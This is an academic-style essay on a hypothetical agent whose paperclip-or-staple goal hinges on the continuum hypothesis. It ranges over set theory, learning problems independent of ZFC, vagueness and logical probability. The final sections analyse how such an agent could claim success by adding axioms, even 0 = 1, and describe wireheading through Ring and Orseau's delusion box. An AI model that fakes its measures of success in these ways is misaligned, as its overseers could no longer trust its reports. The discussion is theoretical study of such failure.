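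He gives an example from physics, using a family of sets of points in spacetime. According to ZFC, there must be a set of exactly the points that all the sets in the family share, but some weaker theories allow that there may not be. He thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether this set really exists than to ask whether two distant events are really simultaneous, which has no answer in relativity until we choose a frame of reference.

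Clarke-Doane also argues that no fact can settle the practical question of what to do, not even a fact about what we ought to do. Suppose we ought to do one thing, but a slightly different concept, which we could use equally well in place of "ought" to guide our behaviour, recommends another. We can know all this and still have to decide which concept to follow. This claim about ethics is controversial, but one can accept his pluralism about sets without it.

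The agent can first try to find out what the person who gave the instruction meant by "set". If that person meant only whatever satisfies ZFC, the question about CH has no answer, and the agent has to choose a concept for itself. Mathematicians in this position can consider which axioms lead to the most interesting theorems. The agent's task is not to advance set theory, so this would be a strange way for it to decide whether to make its wire into paperclips or staples. It needs a purpose to choose a concept of set, but the instruction that was supposed to provide the purpose does so only after the agent has chosen a concept. If Clarke-Doane is right, the agent might as well decide by checking whether the office needs staples.

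## Can an undecided statement matter to an ordinary goal?

An agent that only wants paperclips still uses mathematics to compute how to bend the wire, estimate demand from samples, and weigh risks by averaging over possible outcomes. If one of these steps depended on the continuum hypothesis (CH), so would the agent's success, even though its goal is not about sets.

### Shoenfield's theorem

Assuming CH does not help the agent prove anything new about what it can compute. Suppose someone proves from ZFC and CH that a certain program eventually outputs 7. This is an arithmetical statement, because we can code each run of the program as a whole number. Now take any model of ZFC. It contains its own version of L, which satisfies ZFC and CH, so the program outputs 7 in L. L leaves out many sets but no whole numbers, so the program also outputs 7 in the full model. The statement is true in every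 model of ZFC, so by Gödel's completeness theorem ZFC proves it without CH.

The same reasoning applies to every arithmetical statement. Assuming that CH is false doesn't help prove such statements either, because forcing can make CH false in any countable model of ZFC without changing its whole numbers. For example, if someone used CH or its negation to prove that P ≠ NP (that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check), there would also be a proof from ZFC alone.

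Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem (1961) extends this to some statements about infinite objects. It covers statements of the form "for every set X of whole numbers there is a set Y of whole numbers such that…", or "there is an X such that for every Y…", where the rest of the statement quantifies only over whole numbers. Such a statement is true in the whole universe exactly when it is true in L. So if ZFC with CH proves it, ZFC alone does too.

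This includes some goals about an endless future. We can code an infinite sequence of daily orders for paperclips as one set of whole numbers, and an infinite production schedule as another. The agent may want to know whether every possible sequence of orders has a schedule that fills it. Shoenfield's theorem applies to this question, so CH makes no difference to the answer. The theorem does not apply to CH itself, which is about sets of real numbers.

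### A learning problem

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues found a problem where the size of the continuum does make a difference (*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, 2017). In their example, as Hart retells it (*Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, 2019), a website chooses which advertisement to show. Each advertisement interests a certain set of visitors, and the site's goal is to show one that will probably interest the next visitor. It doesn't know how often each visitor comes, so it has to base its choice on a sample.

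In the abstract version, the possible visitors are the real numbers between 0 and 1, and there is an advertisement for every finite set of them. An unknown distribution over countably many visitors determines who comes. A learner is a function that takes a sample of some fixed size and returns a finite set of visitors. With probability at least 2/3, this set must account for more than 2/3 of the site's future traffic. This is hard because the sample size is fixed in advance. If the sample has 100 visitors and the traffic comes equally from a million, the set must include hundreds of thousands of visitors who were not in the sample.

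Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learner exists if and only if the continuum is smaller than ℵ_ω, the first size above all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. ZFC does not decide whether it is. The proof uses a game in which Alice receives a finite set S of visitors and sends some of them to Bob, who must name a finite set containing all of S. If the visitors were numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Alice could send only the highest-numbered visitor in S, and Bob could name everyone up to that visitor. If CH is true, sending two visitors is enough. The players use the ordering from the argument about Freiling's axiom, in which each real number has only countably many predecessors. For each real number, they agree on a numbered list of its predecessors. Alice sends the last member x of S, together with the member of S that comes latest on x's list. Bob names x and everyone on x's list up to and including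 the other visitor Alice sent. In general, sending k + 1 visitors is enough exactly when the total number of possible visitors is at most ℵ_k.

A strategy for this game can be turned into a learner. Suppose Alice never needs more than two visitors, and 18 visitors are drawn at random. Bob can recover all 18 from two of them, and the last visitor drawn is one of those two with probability at most 2/18. If it is not, Bob can name the last visitor from two of the first 17. So a learner that sees 17 visitors, and names everyone Bob would name from any one or two of them, misses the next visitor with probability at most 1/9, which meets the standard. If the continuum is ℵ₂, Alice needs three visitors, and the same calculation gives a sample size of 26. A learner can also be turned into a strategy for Alice, because she can leave out any visitor that the learner would name from the others. If the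 continuum is larger than ℵ_ω, no fixed number of visitors is always enough for Alice, so no sample size is enough for a learner.

Hart objects that these learners are arbitrary functions, not algorithms. The construction uses the axiom of choice to order the real numbers and to choose all the lists. Hart shows that no learner belongs to the Borel functions, a broad class built from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits. The argument is simplest when Alice's rule is continuous and drops one visitor from each set of a given size. Small shifts in the visitors' positions cannot change which one she drops, so she always drops, say, the third from the left. The third visitor could then be anywhere between its neighbours without changing Alice's message, so Bob would have to name infinitely many people. Hart thinks we should conclude that this kind of learning is impossible, whatever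 the size of the continuum.

Pestov (2020), in *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence of real-valued…*, extends Hart's result to all measurable functions, the functions that standard probability theory can handle. He suggests that the independence could arise only because other functions are allowed. A real website has finitely many visitors, or at most countably many, identified by account number, so the simple strategy works without any assumption about the continuum.

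Researchers have since found other learning problems whose solvability is independent of ZFC. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) study a learner that sees only members of an unknown category and must pick a category from a fixed collection. Their collection is built from a set A of size ℵ_ω and a sequence of extra points called markers. Each category is either a single point or the whole of A plus one marker. If the sample contains several points of A and no marker, the learner must guess a marker, and a wrong guess causes many errors if that marker turns up often. A randomised learner can pick from a long list of markers, so it rarely picks one that turns up often. ZFC proves that this works, so an agent that can toss a coin doesn't need to know how large the continuum is. A deterministic learner must use the sample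 itself to vary its choice. It can do so if the continuum is larger than ℵ_ω, but not if the generalised continuum hypothesis (which extends CH to all infinite sizes) is true. A large continuum therefore helps here, whereas it made the website's problem unsolvable.

### A game that both players expect to lose

An agent might also encounter CH when calculating the value of a gamble. In *An Undecidable Statement Regarding Zero-Sum Games*, Fey considers games in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and whatever one wins the other loses. If CH is true, the player whose number comes later in Alice and Bob's ordering can be the one who wins 1 from the other.

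Suppose both players choose at random, with every number equally likely. Whatever number the agent picks, only countably many numbers come before it, so the opponent's number is almost surely not one of them. Each of the agent's choices therefore has an expected payoff of −1, and their average is also −1. The same calculation gives −1 for the opponent. The two expected payoffs add up to −2, although the actual payoffs always add up to 0.

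Fey asks whether any game of this general kind, with bounded payoffs and with all the averages in the calculation well defined, has expected payoffs that do not add up to 0. CH implies that one does. A different assumption about sets of real numbers, also consistent with ZFC, implies that none does. ZFC therefore does not decide the question.

On the usual calculation, both players should pay almost 1 to get out of the game. But they can't both be right about their average losses, because in every round one player gains what the other loses. Nobody could run the game, because a referee would have to apply the ordering to decide who had won, and the axiom of choice guarantees that an ordering exists without describing it. If the players choose from a finite or countable set, such as the numbers with a finite decimal expansion, the expected payoffs always add up to 0.

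### Can every set of outcomes have a probability?

The usual calculation fails in Fey's game because the set of pairs for which the agent wins has no well-defined area. We cannot always avoid such problems by giving a probability to every set of outcomes. Consider a spinner that stops at a random point on a circle. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali used the axiom of choice to show that we cannot give every set of points a probability if rotating a set never changes its probability. If CH is true, this is impossible even if we drop the rotation condition and require only that single points have probability 0 and that the probabilities of countably many non-overlapping sets add up.

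The argument, due to Stanisław Ulam, assumes CH and uses the same kind of ordering. Each point x has countably many predecessors, which can be numbered with different whole numbers. For a point y and a number n, let A(y, n) be the set of later points x whose numbering gives y the number n. All but countably many points are later than y, so at least one of the sets A(y, 1), A(y, 2) and so on has positive probability. There are uncountably many points y but only countably many numbers, so for some n, uncountably many of the sets A(y, n) have positive probability. These sets don't overlap, because each x's numbering uses n at most once. But non-overlapping sets can't all have positive probability if there are uncountably many of them, because infinitely many would have probabilities above some fixed positive fraction, and their total would be more than 1.

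The philosopher Daniel Hoek used this result to argue against CH in 2021. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, explains the argument with a lamp connected to the spinner in some unknown way. If the lamp blinks after 794 of 1,000 spins, a scientist will conclude that its chance of blinking is about 80 per cent. But perhaps it blinks when the spinner lands in a nonmeasurable set, to which the standard theory assigns no probability. Hoek thinks the data cannot rule this out, so the scientist's method is reliable only if every event has a chance. He argues that the method is reliable, so every event has a chance and CH is false. If he is right, an agent that only wants to predict a lamp relies on CH being false.

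Li replies that the scientist may ignore nonmeasurable sets. One of his reasons is that a hypothesis involving such a set gives the data no likelihood, so it cannot fit the data as well as the 80 per cent hypothesis does. This seems weak, because if we cannot score a hypothesis, we cannot conclude that it fits worse. His better reason is that nobody can use the hypothesis. Even if we could measure the spinner's position with infinite precision, we could not tell whether it had landed in the set, because the set depends on a choice function that nobody can specify. Real instruments only locate the spinner within some interval, and intervals are measurable.

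He also argues that probability theory doesn't need the full axiom of choice. In 1970 Robert Solovay assumed that an inaccessible cardinal exists and constructed a model of ZF with a weaker choice axiom in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The weaker axiom is enough for nearly all of classical analysis. In this model every set of points on the spinner has a probability, but no set of real numbers has intermediate size. So Hoek's step from chances to the falsity of CH depends on the axiom of choice, and observing lamps gives no evidence for that axiom.

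Yoaav Isaacs, Alan Hájek and John Hawthorne raised a further worry in 2022. Suppose the agent gives even a small probability to the hypothesis that a particular nonmeasurable set controls the lamp. If it also wants its probabilities to respect the spinner's symmetry, it may be unable to assign any probability to the lamp blinking. Li answers that the agent should not assign a probability to that hypothesis. This is a reasonable policy for an agent that could never test the hypothesis, though it does not show that the hypothesis is false.

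Pestov describes a case with an explicit learning rule, the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by a majority vote among the closest examples. Suppose every point between 0 and 1, apart from 0 itself, is at distance 1 from 0 and at distance 2 from every other point. Half the time we draw 0, which has the label "no", and half the time we draw a point uniformly from the interval, with the label "yes". The nearest examples to any new point are copies of 0, so the rule wrongly answers "no" about half the time, however many examples it has. But with these distances, a distribution must give a probability to every set of points. By Ulam's argument, no distribution that is uniform on the interval can do this if CH is true. The problem arises only in spaces where no countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to all the others, so it doesn't affect an agent with ordinary data.

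### Fair rankings of endless futures

An agent that cares about all future generations equally may need the axiom of choice, though not CH. Suppose there is an endless line of people, each with welfare 0 or 1, and the agent wants to rank all possible futures. It might reasonably require that swapping two people's welfare makes no difference, and that a future is better if someone gains and nobody loses. These conditions do not determine how to compare 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because no finite number of swaps turns one into the other. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson used the axiom of choice to prove that a complete and consistent ranking satisfying both conditions exists.

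The economist William Zame showed in 2007 that any such ranking involves a nonmeasurable set. To see why, suppose a separate fair coin toss sets each person's welfare in each of two futures. If the ranking is measurable, the two futures are equally likely to be the better one. Finitely many swaps cannot change which is better, so by a standard theorem the probability that a given future is better is 0 or 1. It can't be 1 for both, so it is 0 for both, and the futures are almost surely equally good. If we then reverse the first person's coin in the first future, the new future is just as random, so it is also almost surely as good as the second future, and therefore as good as the original first future. But these two versions differ only in one person's welfare, so one of them should be better, which contradicts the assumption that the ranking is measurable.

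So Solovay's model contains no such ranking. In 2010, Luc Lauwers proved that such a ranking also yields a non-Ramsey set, another object that requires the axiom of choice. He concluded that a fair ranking must either leave some futures uncompared or have no explicit description. An agent could not consult a complete fair ranking, even though ZFC proves that such rankings exist, but it can follow an incomplete one. For example, it can prefer one future to another if the first's running total of welfare is eventually always higher.

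### What a finite agent can use

The continuum hypothesis or the axiom of choice matters in these cases because each problem allows arbitrary infinite objects, such as a learner that no program can implement or an ordering that no referee can apply. A finite agent, by contrast, takes readings of limited precision, stores finitely many of them and runs programs on them.

For the website, we can make this precise with Shoenfield's theorem. Suppose the agent has a program for choosing advertisements. The claim that this program is a successful learner has the form "for every set X of whole numbers…", where X codes a distribution over countably many visitors and the rest is arithmetical. By Shoenfield's theorem, forcing cannot change whether this claim is true, because forcing does not change L. If the program were a successful learner, it would still be one after we used forcing to make the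 continuum larger than ℵ_ω. But no learners exist when the continuum is that large. So no program is a successful learner, and the size of the continuum determines only whether there is a learner that nobody could run.

Someone could still tell the agent to make paperclips if such a function exists and staples if it doesn't. Its goal would then depend on the size of the continuum. Whether it is rational to care about something that makes no observable difference is a separate question. But an agent that only wants to show people advertisements they like can ignore the continuum and look at what they click on.

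## Is it rational to care about a question that may have no answer?

The agent's score depends on whether CH is true, but CH affects nothing the agent could observe and may not even have a truth value. One might advise the agent to stop caring about it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of advice for vague statements, such as "Harry is bald" when Harry has a middling amount of hair. We can count Harry's hairs and still not know whether he is bald, much as we can know all the axioms of ZFC and still not know whether CH is true.

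### Bacon's thesis

In *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), the philosopher Andrew Bacon argues that a proposition is vague exactly when it is irrational to care intrinsically about whether it is true. To care about something intrinsically is to care about it for its own sake. For example, it is reasonable to wonder whether a fossil is very old, but once we know its exact age, it would be strange to keep hoping that it also counts as "very old".

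Two cases have the same definite facts, including that the agent has made 1,000 paperclips, but CH is true in the first and false in the second. The agent's score is 1,000 in the first case and 0 in the second. If CH is vague in the way that "very old" is, then according to Bacon it is irrational to prefer the first case. A rational agent would then give 1,000 paperclips the same score whether CH is true or false, though Bacon's thesis doesn't determine what that score should be.

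Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, agrees with Bacon about many examples. If we know exactly how much a sensation hurts, it would be bizarre to hope that it falls just short of counting as a pain. But Spencer thinks other cases are different, such as that of Darryl, who looks away for 31 seconds while watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. Looking away for one second would have been permissible and five minutes would not, and 31 seconds is a borderline case. Even if Darryl knows every precise detail of what happened, he may still hope that he did nothing wrong, and we would think less of him if he didn't care. Similarly, someone who keeps kosher may care whether a borderline food was kosher, even after learning exactly what was in it.

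Spencer's other main example is truth. People who pursue inquiry for its own sake want their beliefs to be true, and this seems rational even when the beliefs are about vague matters. If Bacon is right, they should not care whether such a belief is true once they know all the precise facts.

This could defend a set theorist who wants a true belief about CH only if CH is either true or false. Spencer follows Bacon in assuming that every vague proposition is one or the other. If CH is neither, no belief about it could be true, and the set theorist cannot get what she wants.

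The wire goal also differs from Darryl's concern for his daughter, because Darryl has a moral reason to care about how long he looked away, whereas nothing about CH makes paperclips more suitable than staples. The goal is more like wanting a glass of water to be at least 65.7 per cent full, for no further reason. Bacon considers even this desire rational, because it is precise, but he considers it irrational to want the glass to be "pretty full" for its own sake. Spencer doubts that the two desires differ in this way, and it does seem odd that only vagueness could make a pointless goal irrational. If CH has a definite truth value, Bacon's thesis doesn't count against the wire goal.

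Spencer also argues that the thesis conflicts with ordinary probability theory, which Bacon accepts. A common justification of probability theory assumes that the ideal credence (degree of belief) is 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. If it is irrational to care about truth in vague matters, then the same credence in "Harry is bald" should be ideal whether or not he is bald. But under that assumption, the ideal credence is 1 if he is bald and 0 if he is not. One could avoid the conflict by saying that the ideal credence is 0 in both "Harry is bald" and "Harry is not bald". Spencer calls this the Fieldian view, after Hartry Field.

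### Field's low credences

Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) is about words that don't pick out one definite thing. For example, people before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight, so it is unclear which of the two they meant by "heavier than". Field proposed that treating a sentence as indeterminate means having credences in it and its negation that add up to less than 1. Someone who is certain that CH is indeterminate would have credence 0 in both CH and its negation. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that CH is determinate might have credence 0.3 in CH and 0.2 in its negation, leaving 0.5 assigned to neither.

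Field can still accept "CH or not CH". In *LEM and determinate truth value*, Field (1998) prefers a variant of supervaluationism, on which a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable interpretation of its words. If CH is true on some acceptable interpretations and false on others, then neither CH nor its negation is true, but "CH or not CH" is true because it is true on all of them. So one can have credence 1 in "CH or not CH" and credence 0 in CH and in its negation.

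The proposal explains why it seems pointless to wonder about an indeterminate question. If we had credence 0.5 in CH, we would treat it like a coin that has landed under a cup, where there is something to find out. Having credence 0 in both CH and its negation amounts to rejecting both answers.

Spencer objects that we can compare indeterminate statements with each other. Suppose Harry and Harrier are both borderline bald, and Harry has fewer hairs. It seems reasonable to have more credence that Harry is bald than that Harrier is, but on Field's proposal both credences are 0. The same problem arises for the size of the continuum. "The continuum is ℵ₂" implies that CH is false, but CH could also be false because the continuum is ℵ₃ or larger. Someone might therefore want more credence in the negation of CH than in "the continuum is ℵ₂", but on Field's proposal both credences are again 0.

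Field could reply that such comparisons are about how many interpretations make a sentence true, not how likely it is to be true. That seems fair, but the agent might then want to use the comparison when deciding what to make.

### Williams on arbitrary choice

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, mentions incompleteness in mathematics as one of many topics where philosophers speak of indeterminacy. In his main example, Alpha is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, will be Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can spend some money on a last party, or give it up now so that Omega will be rich.

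| What Alpha does | Value if Alpha is Omega | Value if Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invests for Omega | 100 | −100 |
| Keeps the money | 10 | −90 |

As with the wire, each option is better in one column, and there may be no fact about which column is right. Williams calls each way of settling the indeterminacy a sharpening. Under a rule called Caprice, Alpha may choose any option that is best on at least one sharpening, so he may either invest or keep the money. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, which requires Alpha to choose arbitrarily, with his chance of choosing each option matching the share of sharpenings on which it is best. Alpha would in effect be treating Omega as someone else if he refused to invest however large the return, and as himself if he invested however small the return.

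In the wire example, Caprice allows the agent to make 1,000 paperclips, which is best if CH is true, or 1,000 staples, which is best if CH is false. It doesn't allow 500 of each, because that is not best in either case. Williams accepts this kind of result. He describes a patient on the borderline between life and death. On his model, if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, the doctors must choose between the best treatment and no treatment. If they were merely unsure whether the patient was alive, a cheap and mediocre treatment might be a sensible compromise.

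The agent also has to remember its earlier choices. If it received the wire in two batches of 500 and chose afresh each time, it might make paperclips from the first batch and staples from the second, which is the forbidden split. After each choice, Williams therefore has the agent set aside every sharpening on which that choice was not the best. Once it has used the first batch for paperclips, it must use the second for paperclips too.

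The philosopher Adam Elga raised a harder problem. Suppose someone offers the agent 10 extra units of wire if it waits five minutes before choosing. It should obviously accept, because it can then make the same choice with more wire. But the agent knows that it will choose between the two products at random, with equal odds. If CH is true, waiting therefore has an expected score of 505, half of 1,010, whereas making paperclips now scores 1,000. If CH is false, waiting has the same expected score, and making staples now scores 1,000. So waiting is not best on any sharpening, and Caprice forbids it.

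One of several replies Williams considers is to apply the rule to whole plans instead of single choices. If CH is true, the best plan is to wait and then make paperclips, and if CH is false, it is to wait and then make staples. Both plans begin with waiting, so the agent should wait.

He is also attracted to a bolder reply, in which the agent assumes that it will act rationally. On the sharpening where CH is true, the rational choice after waiting is paperclips, so on that sharpening the agent is certain that it will make paperclips. Waiting then scores 1,010. When the agent chooses, it makes up its mind about the indeterminate question, although it has no grounds for its new belief. An agent that made paperclips would come to believe CH because it had made paperclips. This seems a lot to accept just so that the agent may wait five minutes, especially as the first reply also allows it to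 wait.

The ban on compromise is difficult to accept in the wire example. The even split scores 500 on every sharpening, but Caprice still rules it out because it never comes first. Under Williams's model, the agent also may not toss a coin to decide what to make, although it may choose arbitrarily with the same chances. Williams finds this intriguing and puzzling. He defends it by arguing that an agent that chooses arbitrarily commits itself to a sharpening, which keeps its later choices consistent, while an agent that tosses a coin stays neutral. But the agent could also stay consistent by remembering how the coin landed, so this is hardly a reason to forbid the toss.

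### Caring about what nobody can observe

A different objection applies even if CH has a definite truth value. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One says yes, because the air vibrates, and the other says no, because nobody has an experience of hearing. Both would expect to hear the same thing on a sound recorder left next to the tree. Yudkowsky concludes that we should ask which experiences a belief leads us to expect or rule out, and give up beliefs that do neither.

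He does not require beliefs to be about experience. We cannot see the atoms in a brick, but they are there. A belief about the strength of gravity is not itself a prediction, but we can use it with the height of a building to predict when we will hear a dropped bowling ball hit the ground.

CH does badly on this test, because adding it as an axiom proves nothing new about the output of any program. Two set theorists can disagree about CH while agreeing about everything that anyone will ever compute, measure or prove from given axioms.

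However, Yudkowsky's test is for beliefs, and people sensibly have goals about things they will never observe. Someone might leave money to great-grandchildren who will be born after her death. She wants them to be well off, not just to die believing that they will be. A question can also have an answer that nobody can find, as with Cleopatra's grapes, or that nobody cares about. Weir (2020), in *Tim Chow on Bivalence and Unknowability*, gives the example of whether an even number of elephants died on a certain day 1,000 years ago. Mathematicians probably don't care, but most would still think the number was either even or odd, apart from borderline cases of "elephant" or "death".

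Weir was replying to Tim Chow's suggestion that mathematicians would give up CH more readily than the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, because they don't care much about CH. Weir suspects that people who think CH has no answer, but think the question about elephants has one, have philosophical reasons. They might believe, for example, that mathematical truth is closely tied to proof. He points out that they would then seem to need similar doubts about undecided statements of arithmetic.

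These examples show that a goal need not be about the agent's own experience, but they do not quite show that it is sensible to care about CH. Someone could have counted the elephants, and the great-grandchildren will notice the money, whereas CH makes no difference to anyone's experience. Spencer discusses a view, often associated with David Hume, that it can be rational to care about anything for its own sake. On that view, the wire goal is eccentric but not irrational. Someone who rejects it might say that the agent is wasting wire, since other people could use the paperclips whether or not CH is true.

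### What a probability for CH could mean

An agent that keeps its goal and is unsure whether CH has an answer might try to assign CH a probability. Standard probability theory requires credence 1 in everything that follows from what one is certain of. An ideal agent certain of ZFC would therefore know every digit of π, but not whether CH is true.

In 1964, Haim Gaifman studied how to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language. We can think of such an assignment as a probability distribution over complete extensions of ZFC (consistent theories that contain ZFC and decide every sentence). The probability of CH is the total probability of the extensions that contain it.

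Abram Demski (2012) proposed a way of choosing a complete theory at random. To apply it to ZFC, we draw one sentence after another, with shorter sentences more likely. We keep each sentence that is consistent with ZFC together with the sentences already kept, and discard the rest. If we continue forever, we eventually decide every sentence, and the probability of CH is the chance that the resulting theory contains it. No program can carry out this procedure exactly, because no program can always tell whether a sentence is consistent with a theory.

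The result depends on the language. If we give CH its own one-letter abbreviation, we will draw it more often and its probability will tend to go up, whereas abbreviating its negation will tend to lower it. Mathematicians could prove the same theorems in either language.

A better procedure would not remove the problem. We can rescale any distribution that gives both CH and its negation nonzero probability so that the extensions containing CH have a total probability of 0.9 and the others 0.1, or the reverse. Both resulting distributions obey the rules of probability and give every theorem of ZFC probability 1, so these requirements do not constrain the probability the agent assigns to CH.

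For arithmetic, an added requirement can settle which probabilities to assign. Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2013) wanted an agent to be able to grow confident in a general statement by checking instances of it. They used Gaifman's condition, which for whole numbers means that the probability of "every number has property P" is the limit of the probabilities that all the numbers up to n have it. If ZFC is consistent, it proves each instance of "no number codes a contradiction", so "ZFC is consistent" must have probability 1. No program could compute such a distribution, because the distribution would give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. But the condition still determines the right answer. It does not settle CH, because no list of instances includes every set of real numbers.

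A logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that a computer can run, though very slowly. It treats probabilities as market prices. A share in CH costs the current probability of CH and would be worth 1 if CH were true. Another program lists more and more theorems of ZFC, and a share counts as possibly worth 1 as long as the theorems listed so far don't rule this out. The inductor sets its prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount of money.

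Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the inductor's credence in an independent sentence approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of CH fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for less than 1/2, another for less than 1/4, another for less than 1/8, and so on, spending less than 1 in total while owning more and more shares. Since ZFC never refutes CH, all of these shares might still be worth 1, so the trader's possible gains would be unlimited. The same argument applied to the negation of CH shows that the price of CH can't approach 1.

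This result does not show whether CH has an answer. If ZFC does not decide its own consistency, an inductor that learns only the theorems of ZFC also has an intermediate limiting credence in "ZFC is consistent", even though that statement is then true. The limit is also not the same for every inductor, because it depends partly on how much money each trading strategy starts with. The credence may therefore reflect only the agent's prior, the assumptions it started with. If there is a single universe of sets, the agent can treat its prior as a first guess and look for evidence that would improve it. If there is no fact about CH, the credence describes only the agent, and is more like the weights an agent might put on different universes than an estimate.

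### What philosophers think

The agent could also consult people who have thought about the question. In their 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether CH has a determinate truth value. According to the survey's website, 38 per cent of those who responded to the question accepted or leaned towards the view that it does, 29 per cent favoured the view that it is indeterminate, and most of the others did not take a side. The philosophers were not asked whether CH is true or false, so the results can help the agent judge how likely it is that there is an answer, but not whether to prefer paperclips. Few philosophers specialise in set theory, which is another reason not to rely too much on the survey. In a small poll of 37 AI models, nearly all answered "indeterminate". This shows how such models tend to respond, but not that 37 independent judges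 agree, since the models learned from much of the same writing.

### Dividing the wire

Suppose the agent settles on a credence of 0.6 in CH and 0.4 in its negation. It should then use all its wire for paperclips, which gives an expected score of 600. The same choice is best for any credence in CH above one half.

The agent might instead value each additional paperclip or staple less than the one before. If the output that counts is worth the square root of its quantity, an agent that makes x paperclips and 1,000 − x staples should maximise 0.6√x + 0.4√(1,000 − x). At the best division, moving a little wire from one product to the other makes no difference, so 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1,000 − x). Then x/(1,000 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so the agent should make about 692 paperclips and 308 staples.

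| Paperclips and staples | Value if CH is true | Value if CH is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 31.6 | 0 | 19.0 |
| 692 and 308 | 26.3 | 17.5 | 22.8 |
| 500 and 500 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

The even split is nearly as good as the best division, so it matters little here whether the agent's credence is exactly right. Caprice would still rule out both divisions, because making only one product is best whichever way CH turns out.

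If the agent follows Field and has credence 0 in both CH and its negation, multiplying each column by its credence gives 0 for every division of the wire. The agent is then indifferent between all of them, and even between using the wire and leaving it alone. But this calculation leaves out the agent's credence of 1 in "CH or not CH". An even split scores 500 in either case, so the agent should be certain of getting 500 from it.

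An agent that guards against the worst case still takes CH into account. If it makes x paperclips and 1,000 − x staples, its worst possible score is the smaller of the two numbers, which is largest when both are 500. The agent therefore splits the wire evenly, without needing a credence in CH. It would do the same even if it were 99 per cent sure of CH.

The agent may also be unsure whether CH has an answer. Let d be the agent's credence that it does, and suppose that CH has a 60 per cent chance of being true if it has an answer. If everything the agent could make is worth 0 when there is no answer, making only paperclips has an expected score of 600d, which is higher than for any other division of the wire, however small d is. The agent should therefore act as if there were an answer, because its choice makes no difference otherwise. But if it could instead sell the wire for a guaranteed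 score of 300, it should make paperclips only if d is more than one half.

The agent could also decide to count only the score it would get under both interpretations of CH if there is no answer. An even split is then worth 500 whether or not there is an answer, while 1,000 paperclips are worth 600d. The agent should make only paperclips if d is more than five sixths, and split the wire evenly if it is less. Among the philosophers in the survey who took a side, about 57 per cent thought CH has a determinate truth value. An agent that used this figure for d would make 500 paperclips and 500 staples.

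## Can an agent satisfy the goal by adopting a new axiom?

Suppose an agent wants the continuum hypothesis (CH), reasons from ZFC, and may add axioms to its theory. It could add CH as an axiom, prove it in one line, and consider its goal satisfied. Whether this achieves anything depends on exactly what the agent wants.

### Five readings of the goal

If the agent wants CH to be true, adopting it as an axiom does not affect whether it is true, because adding a sentence to a list of axioms does not create or destroy any sets of real numbers.

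An agent might want ZFC to prove CH, which is a fixed-system proof goal. If the agent adopts a new axiom, it reasons in a larger theory, but ZFC still has the same theorems. If ZFC is consistent, CH is not one of them.

An agent might want some consistent extension of ZFC to prove CH. If ZFC is consistent, this goal is already satisfied, because ZFC with CH is such an extension. The goal is weak, since another consistent extension proves the negation of CH. If ZFC is inconsistent, so are all its extensions, and no new axiom can satisfy the goal.

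An agent can satisfy a current-system proof goal by adopting a new axiom, because the goal requires only that CH be provable in whatever theory the agent holds when someone judges its success. In the wire example, an agent with this goal can make 1,000 staples because the stapling machine is nearer, then add the negation of CH as an axiom and score 1,000. Without the new axiom, the same staples score 0.

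The agent could also add the axiom 0 = 1. Its theory would then prove every sentence, which would satisfy any current-system proof goal. In the wire example, both conditions would hold, and any mixture of paperclips and staples would score 1,000. We could require the agent's theory to be consistent, but the requirement would have to be that no contradiction follows from its axioms, not that the theory proves its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves that too. Even with this requirement, the agent could choose freely between CH and its negation.

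Lastly, the agent might want to believe CH. People can adopt an axiom without believing it. For example, a set theorist can spend years proving theorems from the axiom that every set is constructible while thinking the axiom is false. But if an agent believes exactly what its theory proves, it will believe CH as soon as it adopts CH as an axiom.

This is a problem for the agent that wants CH to be true. Once it has adopted CH as an axiom, it will believe CH and therefore believe that its goal is satisfied, even though adopting the axiom achieved nothing by the standard it had before.

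### The delusion box

Researchers who study artificial agents call this kind of false success wireheading. The name refers to 1950s experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire. An agent wireheads if it raises its measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to track.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes the idea with a "delusion box", which represents any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Each action includes a small program for the box to run, which can leave the observations unchanged or replace them with anything the agent chooses.

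One of their idealised agents maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that its environment contains such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if honest work earns the full reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever P is above 1/(2 − r). For example, if honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one.

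An agent whose goal is to make certain observations also uses the box, if faking them is quicker than bringing them about. So does an agent that tries to predict its observations, because it can feed itself a predictable sequence. The exception is an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It learns very little from observations it has programmed itself, so it does not use the box consistently.

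Ring and Orseau remark that from its own perspective the agent is "just doing its job". The reward maximiser is maximising a number, as its designers built it to do.

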